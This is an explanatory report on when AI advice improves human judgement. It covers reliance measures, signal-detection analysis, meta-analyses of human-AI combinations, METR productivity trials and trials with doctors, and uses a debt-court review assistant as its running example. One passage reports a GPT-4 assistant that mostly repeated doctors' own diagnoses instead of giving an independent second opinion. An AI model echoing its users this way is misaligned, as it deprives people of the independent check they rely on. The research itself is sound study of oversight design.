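# When using AI improves human judgement: stated reasoning, checkable evidence and feedback on outcomes

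## What it means for AI use to improve a person's judgement

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person decides a question after receiving an AI system's recommendation. AI systems advise doctors who screen for breast cancer and banks that assess loan applications, among many others. The review of debt cases in an American court is a convenient example because each question has a yes-or-no answer and the evidence is in a file.

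If someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company that sued can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. The court must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In California, for instance, a company that bought the debt from the original lender must have sued within four years of the debtor's last payment. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check each case, and a file runs to about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe an assistant they built for this task and tested with law students. For each requirement, it shows a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation, and the supporting sentence from the file, with its page number. The reviewer picks one of the same two answers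 below. Attorneys and judges still make the final decision.

This arrangement, in which an AI recommends and a person decides, is called AI-as-adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. This is partly because a court can hold an expert accountable but not an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. The result depends on whether the person can tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones, however accurate the AI is.

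To tell whether a reviewer decided well, we need the correct answer, or ground truth, established independently of both the reviewer and the AI. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students label every file separately and took the majority answer. They did not use the court's past rulings because shortage of time may have distorted them. The labellers agreed with one another only 88 percent of the time on the question about the last payment and the four-year limit. Ground truth usually contains some error, and for a question such as whether a defendant will be rearrested, it does not exist until years later.

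### When the person and the AI disagree

Suppose the reviewer answers first, then sees the AI's recommendation, then gives a final answer. The first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them, the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. The other four are the possible results of a disagreement, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses these four to measure reliance.

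| First answer | AI's recommendation | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly keeping one's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly keeping it (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly switching |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly switching (overreliance) |

If a reviewer works out that the four years have run out, but then sees "Satisfied" on the screen and accepts it, the reviewer has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A debtor may then lose a case that the company had no right to bring.

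A person's agreement with an AI doesn't show whether they relied on it. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that a person who ends up with the AI's answer may have followed it or may simply have thought the same. Telling these apart requires a record of the person's answer before they saw the AI's. The court screen shows the recommendation from the beginning, so there is no such record. One can still compare reviewers with and without the assistant, but cannot tell which of the four results a given reviewer produced on a given file.

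Reliance here means the act of following the AI's advice, whereas trust is an attitude. A client may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option available. Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

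Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten counted every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as overreliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. Another ten counted only cases where the person had first disagreed with the recommendation. The wider count includes errors that people would have made without the advice, so an overreliance figure means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

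### Following often and telling right from wrong

A reviewer who often follows the AI's advice may still be unable to tell when it is right. The ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice is called discrimination.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The reviewer alone would get 800 right, the AI alone 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right on 720 questions and both wrong on 20. They disagree on the remaining 260, where the AI is right 180 times and the reviewer 80 times. If the reviewer follows a share *h* of the right advice and a share *f* of the wrong advice in these disagreements, and never changes an answer that the AI shares, the number of right final answers is

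720 + 180*h* + 80(1 − *f*).

This is the model of Berger, Analytis and colleagues with numbers filled in. Five imaginary reviewers would do as follows.

| Reviewer | Right advice followed (*h*) | Wrong advice followed (*f*) | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 800 |
| Switches half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 900 |
| Switches mostly when the AI is right | 90% | 40% | 930 |
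| Switches only when the AI is right | 100% | 0% | 980 |

The top three rely on the AI to very different degrees, but none of them is any more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong. More reliance helps them only because this AI is better than they are, and the order would reverse if it were worse.

Signal detection theory measures the difference as discrimination, d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*), where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. The reviewer who switches at random scores 0, and the one who follows 90 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice scores about 1.5. A second quantity, c = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)], measures general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality, and is negative for people who accept readily. (When someone follows all or none of the advice, z is infinite, so analysts usually add a half to each count.)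 How readily people should accept advice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to catching errors in AI-assisted work, treats overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same split to what is lost. The reviewer who switches at random in 130 of the 260 disagreements gets 850 right. If the files always contain enough for an ideal reader to settle the question, 980 was attainable. An ideal reader limited to 130 switches would switch only where the AI was right, and would reach 930. So of the 130 correct answers the reviewer lost, 50 come from switching too seldom and 80 from switching in the wrong cases. A manager who tells this reviewer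 to trust the AI more can recover at most the 50.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise a serious objection to grading reliance case by case. They imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. They would rather call reliance appropriate when the person follows the AI wherever it is *expected* to do better, given what the person knows at the time. That seems right as a standard for judging people, especially where chance decides the outcome. The objection has less force for the court file, where a careful reader could have found the date of the last payment. The four results are still useful for diagnosing a set-up over many cases, as long as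 nobody uses them to blame a reviewer for one unlucky decision.

### Three things "improvement" can mean

The most modest claim is that people decide better with AI than alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this human augmentation. It uses "synergy" for a harder standard, that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

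The reviewer with 850 right answers has achieved augmentation but not synergy, since the AI alone would have scored 900. This pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that on average, combinations of a person and an AI do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In a yes-or-no task, each override either gains or loses a right answer compared with the AI alone, so overriding improves the score only if the person is right in more than half of the overrides. The random switcher is right in 40 of 130 overrides, while the reviewer with 930 right answers is right in 48 of 66.

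Synergy is not always the right goal. If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation may be worthwhile even though the AI alone would have done better, and the 50-answer gap between 850 and 900 is part of what is lost by keeping a person in charge. If nothing requires a person to decide, Fok and Weld raise the question of whether the AI should work alone.

A third meaning concerns the person rather than the decision. In the ordinary sense, someone's judgement has improved if they later judge better *without* the AI. High scores with the AI are not evidence of this. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI use and human skill, describes how work done with AI can improve while the person's own skill declines, because the AI carries out the effortful steps through which people build that skill.

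This kind of improvement is easy to measure badly. If the reviewer's score falls from 850 to 800 on the day the assistant goes offline, their own judgement has not necessarily worsened, since they scored 800 before it arrived. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the general point that such a drop may reflect the loss of the tool rather than worse judgement. A fair comparison sets the reviewer's unaided score against that of similar people who spent the same months working without the AI. If they now get 820 right and the reviewer gets 780 right, the assistant has improved the decisions made with its help but weakened the reviewer's own judgement.

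AI use can also improve a person's judgement without improving their current decisions. For example, a supervisor might have trainees decide every case alone and show them the AI's answer only after the decision is final. The AI wouldn't improve those decisions, but the trainees might still be better reviewers in a year.

### Three conditions that might help

A person can get better at telling an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones only if the errors follow a pattern or the evidence reveals them. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random and leave no trace, the best policy is always to follow whichever party, person or AI, is more accurate on average. Three conditions might make detectable errors easier to notice, though each is a hypothesis that could fail in a different way.

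AI use can improve people's judgement when they state their own reasoning before they accept the AI's answer. If they see the AI's recommendation first, they may look for reasons to agree with it and never form an independent view. The remedy, which designers call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. A reviewer who has written "last payment March 2019, complaint filed 2024, too late" will notice the conflict when the screen shows "Satisfied", and can see at which step the AI's reasoning differs from their own. Writing down reasons also keeps people in practice, which the third kind of improvement depends on. But it takes time and effort, and people may defend what they have written. Overreliance would then fall only because underreliance had risen, and people would be no better at telling good advice from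 bad.

Another condition is that people can check the answer without trusting the AI. This helps because confirming an answer sometimes takes much less effort than finding it. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. A person may have to try every turning to discover whether there is a way through, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it with a finger. Checking of this kind can make even an AI that is usually wrong useful. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers in which the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but the person can always recognise when it is. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would reach 82 percent by accepting the AI's right answers and solving the rest unaided.

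Many explanations don't help a person check whether the AI's answer is right. An AI that highlights the words that most influenced its verdict on a film review may show how it reached that verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. Some checks can show that something exists but not that it is absent. A path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a quotation from the court file can show that the complaint gives a payment date, but no quotation can show that evidence for that date is missing from all 55 pages.

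The remaining condition is outcome feedback, which means that people are told, after a decision, what the correct answer was or what happened next. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), this feedback lets people learn over many cases how good they are and how good the AI is. If the person and the AI are good at different kinds of case, the person can learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own judgement. A reviewer might discover that the assistant misreads scanned bank statements but almost never gets an address wrong. This only works if the feedback is accurate and arrives soon enough for people to connect it with the decision. In the debt court, much of it never arrives. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of these cases, so the person with the best reason to point out a mistake is usually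 absent, and a reviewer who lets an expired claim through may never find out.

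## Measuring whether decisions got better

Testing whether any of these conditions improves decisions requires three scores: how often the person is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the person is right when using the AI. All three should come from the same cases, or from random samples of one pool, and the evaluator needs to know the correct answer for each case. If the group with the AI happens to get easier cases, its score will be higher even if the AI didn't help.

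The person's score without the AI is the hardest to measure, because nobody can judge a case afresh after seeing the AI's answer. Evaluators can record the person's answer before showing the recommendation, though this may change how people treat the advice. Alternatively, they can randomly choose which people or cases get the AI. This doesn't change how people normally work, but it measures only the average effect.

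### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. Then both are right on 56 cases (70 percent of 80), only the person on 14, only the AI on 24, and neither on 6. Now suppose the person scores 76 when deciding with the AI's advice.

| How the answer is chosen | Right answers |
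|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 |
| Coin toss whenever the two disagree | 75 |
| Person with the AI's advice | 76 |
| AI alone (or always following it) | 80 |
| Perfect choice whenever the two disagree | 94 |

A company selling the AI could truthfully report that it raised the score from 70 to 76. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the AI would have got four more answers right without the person. Better choices could also have added 18 right answers.

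The coin does almost as well as the person, because it gets 19 of the 38 disagreements right. So a six-point gain over the person alone is hardly any evidence of good judgement.

The figure of 94 depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases, which can't be worked out from their totals of 70 and 80. If the AI is right wherever the person is right, always choosing the correct answer when either has it gives only 80, the same as the AI alone. If they are never wrong on the same case, it gives 100. An evaluator therefore has to record both results for each case.

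One hundred cases are also too few to tell whether 76 is really worse than 80. Suppose the person overrode the AI 14 times, rightly in 5 cases and wrongly in 9. Even if right and wrong overrides were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 percent of the time. The evaluator would need roughly 700 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point gap like this one.

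The right baseline depends on the decision. A court that will keep its reviewers either way should compare 76 with 70, and one that could let the AI decide alone should compare 76 with 80. A designer deciding whether a better screen or better training is worth the money should look at the gap between 76 and 94.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that reported all three scores. They found 106, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and took 370 results from them. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI, so nearly all of this evidence is about AI as an adviser.

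The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score with the AI − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, pooled across the two groups, measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that people with the AI scored about 2.3 points below the baseline on average.

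| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
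| The same, where the person alone was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

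Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered most. One team had run the same experimental design on different tasks, with the same screen and pool of participants. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

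The figures for the 100 cases support that reading. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, exactly one of them was right on about 48 percent of the hotel reviews. People chose the right answer in about 60 percent of those cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69 percent. On the birds, people chose correctly in about 86 percent of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61 percent. So people could tell good advice from bad when identifying birds, but would have done better on the reviews by always following the AI. This is a problem for anyone designing oversight, because organisations usually bring in an AI where they expect it to be stronger than people, as it was on the reviews.

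The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular set-up, because sampling error explains only about 2 percent of the variation between the results and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive (0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps or harms.

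Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer impressive results, probably affects the comparison with people alone. Small experiments in that comparison reported larger gains than big ones, a common sign of such bias, so +0.64 may be too high. The comparison with the better party showed no such sign, and its negative figure stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper was removed.

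### What has changed with newer models

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published the first results of AutoAnalysis, a successor that covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find, read and code the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI had an average gain of 0.53 over people alone. Only 171 of those results include a score for the AI alone. In these, the average difference between people working with AI and the better of people alone or the AI alone is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

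That loss is nominally bigger than before, but the intervals overlap, and leaving out eight outlying experiments brings it to −0.20. The safer conclusion is that the old pattern has persisted in an almost entirely new set of studies. But dividing the work between person and AI is now associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations are now associated with a larger gain over people alone. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably missing.

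The best recent evidence that AI helps comes from people who converse with it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 percent right. The language model GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, and people working with it did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39 percent right alone, raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers.

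Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation from the AI but could not reply. On average, these people also did better than both the AI and people working alone. Their gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and were 21 to 38 percent of the gain that perfect choice would have given. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people who didn't.

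So an AI that people can question may help them in ways that a recommendation alone doesn't. But this evidence is a limited basis for redesigning a court screen, because the questions came from tests with clear answers and both models date from 2024. The models' age matters because a person can add far less to a model that scores 95 percent alone than to one that scores 71 percent.

The result on the AI's wrong answers is also relevant to an objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 meta-analysis. A referee argued that average performance misses the main reason for keeping people involved. Hospitals and courts want a person there to catch rare, terrible mistakes, and an error rate of 1 or even 0.1 percent can cripple a software system. In the 100-case example, the AI alone makes 20 mistakes and the person with its advice makes 24. If two of the AI's mistakes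 each do 30 times the usual harm, and the person catches both and makes only ordinary mistakes, the AI alone does 78 times the harm of an ordinary mistake and the person with the AI does 24 times.

The objection is sound, and the published meta-analysis recommends scores that weight errors by how serious their consequences are. But evaluators still need to measure whether people catch the terrible mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann's result suggests that people who have seen an AI's advice catch fewer of its errors than they would have avoided unaided, but more than the AI catches alone. An ordinary test would contain too few terrible mistakes to settle the matter. If they occur in 0.1 percent of cases, a thousand cases contain one on average, so evaluators have to deliberately collect or construct dangerous cases.

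### More agreement, higher scores, no better judgement

An experiment published in November 2026 shows how a rising score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the model GPT-5.1, which had seen both the photographs and the technical specifications. Three car experts supplied the reference answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75 percent of them.

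One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The other two groups saw the same screens with written explanations added. The researchers hoped people would look more closely when the photographs and specifications conflicted.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right decisions |
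|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 50.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Separate advice added | 54.1% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 53.9% | 21.1% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 58.0% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance. It rises by a statistically significant five points from the plainest screen to the fullest. Yet every group would have scored 75 percent by accepting all the advice. Across all four groups, people overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one.

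The fuller screen made people much readier to accept advice but not noticeably better at spotting errors. People who saw it accepted 77 percent of the right advice, up from 68 percent, but overrode only 35 percent of the wrong advice, down from 44 percent. Discrimination (d′) rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while c fell from about −0.31 to −0.56, reflecting the greater readiness to accept advice. The score improved because there was three times as much right advice as wrong. If the AI had been right less than about 47 percent of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score.

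People accepted more advice of both kinds when they could see that the photographs and specifications matched, although the researchers had made the AI just as accurate when the two conflicted. Seeing a conflict did not change how much advice people accepted.

Everyone in the experiment received the AI's advice, so it cannot show whether people judged better with the AI than they would have alone. Participants also did not answer before seeing the advice, so "followed" means only that their final answer matched it.

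### Why people's own impressions are not enough

Asking users whether the AI helps is much easier than measuring whether their decisions improved. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the meta-analysis, Vaccaro warned that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. The clearest evidence that users can badly misjudge whether AI helps them comes from software development, though the outcome measured there was working time, not decision quality.

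Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability, and the programmers recorded the time they spent. The trial measured the percentage change in average time when AI was allowed, compared with when it was not.

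The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The programmers recorded their own hours but still badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, probably because each of them did each task only once. They knew how long a task took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. A reviewer in the debt court has the same problem, because they never see the decision they would have made unaided. The reviewer also doesn't find out whether the decision was right, while a programmer finds out whether the code works.

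The slowdown is out of date, and Becker and colleagues never presented it as a general result. It concerned programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18 percent for programmers from the original group (with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for new recruits (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

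Even these figures probably understate the benefit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, so the study tended to miss the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Lower pay and the difficulty of timing people who run several AI agents at once also made the estimates less reliable. METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

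People's impressions have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the *value* of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, since people also use AI for things that were not worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. The survey does not show whether any of these estimates were accurate.

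Studies can avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone an AI and varying which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all had eight working hours to speed up the same program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Because this design compares two AIs with each other, it can't show how people would do with neither. But for an organisation whose staff already use AI every day, comparing two AIs may be more useful.

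### How a set-up can look better than it is

Judging by AutoAnalysis, the most common mistake is leaving out the AI's own score, which hides any cases where the person made the result worse than the AI's alone. Testing the AI unfairly can hide the same thing. If reviewers use the latest model with the whole file, but the "AI alone" score comes from last year's model reading a summary, the reviewers will seem to add more than they do. Conversely, the AI will seem to add more than it does if AI-assisted people are compared with people who lack the time or tools they would normally have.

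Some outcome measures can also make an AI look more useful than it is. Earlier studies of programmers counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. In the debt court, files reviewed per hour and the share of recommendations that reviewers accept would have the same problem.

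Results also depend on who picks the cases. METR (2026) estimated from 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent that AI had made tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The analysis covered only tasks on which people had chosen to use the agent, and its author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. A court would similarly overestimate how much its assistant helps if it tested it only on clean, well-scanned files.

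A study with many participants can still mislead if it uses too few cases. If a thousand people answer the same 20 questions, their answers are good evidence about those questions but not necessarily about others. In the older advice experiment, people using the AI did better on questions from the American law school admission test than either people or the AI did alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated those questions as a sample of all the questions that might have been on the test, they could no longer conclude that the advantage would carry over to new ones.

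Ground truth can be biased towards the AI if the labellers who establish it have seen the AI's answers. They may accept some of its mistakes, and the test will then count those mistakes as correct, as well as the decisions of reviewers who agreed with them. Labellers therefore need to work separately from one another and without seeing the AI's recommendations.

An AI may also be more accurate in the test than in use. Any change that makes people agree with it more often then raises the test score, as the fuller screen did for the used cars, and the designers may mistake this for better judgement. A simple safeguard is to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. If people's decisions improve where the AI was right and get worse where it was wrong, they may only be agreeing more often, and their score will fall if the AI starts to make more mistakes.

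## Deciding who judges first and how to combine the answers

An organisation that uses both people and an AI to judge cases must decide who answers first and who settles disagreements. In the debt court, the reviewer sees the assistant's recommendation as soon as the file opens. The court could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has answered, or ask a colleague to settle every case on which the reviewer and the assistant disagree. Neither change requires a more accurate AI.

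| Arrangement | What happens | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The person sees the AI's answer together with the case | The same person |
| Own answer first | The person answers, sees the AI's answer and may revise | The same person |
| Advice on request | The person sees the AI's answer only after asking for it | The same person, if they ask |
| Advice on disagreement | The person answers, and sees the AI's answer only if it differs | The same person |
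| Tie-breaker | A person and the AI answer separately | A second person |
| Selective automation | The AI decides the cases on which it is confident, and people decide the rest | Nobody, on the automated cases |

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers use cognitive forcing to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. But people may become attached to their own answer instead.

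The best-known early test of this idea, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), used a task about food choices. It compared cognitive forcing designs with simpler screens that showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "Need for Cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

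Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers in China to answer either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answers, and half contained a deliberate mistake but were written in the same professional style. When the recommendation was misleading, those who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of giving a fully correct answer (interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the recommendation matched the panel's answer, their odds were 0.82 times as high, but the interval (0.60 to 1.13) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

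Whether answering first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first get 70 percent right with good advice and 30 percent right with misleading advice. By Yan's estimates, answering first would lower their score by about 4 points when the advice is good and raise it by about 15 when it is misleading. It would raise the overall score only if more than about 22 percent of the advice was misleading. The loss with good advice is uncertain and may be zero, but an experiment in which half the advice is wrong makes answering first look more useful than it would be with an accurate AI.

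In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either at once or only if they pressed a key. When they had to ask for it, they did so in 27 percent of trials and were then more likely to follow it. But when they didn't ask, they missed advice that would have corrected some of their mistakes. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. Advice on request depends on people noticing when they need help, so people who are confidently wrong are unlikely to ask for it.

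In another of these experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their reported choices imply that about 88 percent of their first answers were right. Their final accuracy was 93.2 percent, slightly higher than the AI's alone but not significantly higher than when they saw its advice from the start. They switched in 59 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16 percent of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad fairly well.

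But showing advice only on disagreement gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake. People switched to a wrong answer in only 0.9 percent of trials, whereas they accepted wrong advice in 2.1 percent when they saw it from the start. In a further 1.9 percent, however, their first answer already matched the AI's mistake, which brings the total to 2.8 percent. A manager who counted only the switches would think that overreliance had more than halved, although more of the AI's mistakes had become final decisions. (The AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block, so these figures rest on few cases.)

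An organisation that makes people answer before they see the AI's answer should therefore record how often they switch to the AI's answer, both when it is right and when it is wrong. If they hardly ever switch in either case, answering first has made them stubborn rather than better at judging when the AI is right. Asking them to give reasons as well has its own drawbacks.

### Trials with doctors

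*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through up to six written cases, giving diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and next steps. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and revised. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

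| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then used AI | 82% |
| Doctors who used AI from the outset | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (the interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The 75 percent score comes from the first answers of the doctors who later used the AI, so their improvement to 82 percent may include some benefit from looking at the case again.

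The trial also found that the AI often repeated the doctor's view when it should have given an independent second opinion. The instructions told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases where it had received them, and in only 3 percent of matched cases where it had not. A designer can avoid this by sending the AI the case without the person's answer.

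A more recent trial suggests that doctors can lose more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI suggestions listed the right diagnosis among their top three for 57.5 percent of complex kidney cases, compared with 37.2 percent for clinicians without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 percent. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestions, so most of the 20-point gap between them and GPT-5 must come from correct suggestions they did not adopt. The clinicians without AI had no other reference sources, so the benefit may be smaller in a hospital.

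Who gives the first opinion can also affect how closely people check it. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each breast scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which the first reader was either a radiologist or an AI. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, because this AI was less accurate than the radiologists (80.8 percent against 85.0 percent). At the rate of cancer found in ordinary screening, using the AI would also have raised the share of women called back from 16.8 to 20.8 percent.

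These trials don't establish that either order is generally more accurate. Answering first leaves a record of the person's unaided answer, but it takes time. The doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial needed about a minute longer per case. That difference was not statistically significant, but an extra minute would matter to the court's attorneys, who have only about four minutes per file.

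### Letting a second person break ties

In all the arrangements so far, the person who gave the first answer also decides whether to abandon it. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, someone else makes that decision. A person and the AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person judges the case and decides the outcome. Every final answer therefore has the approval of at least one person.

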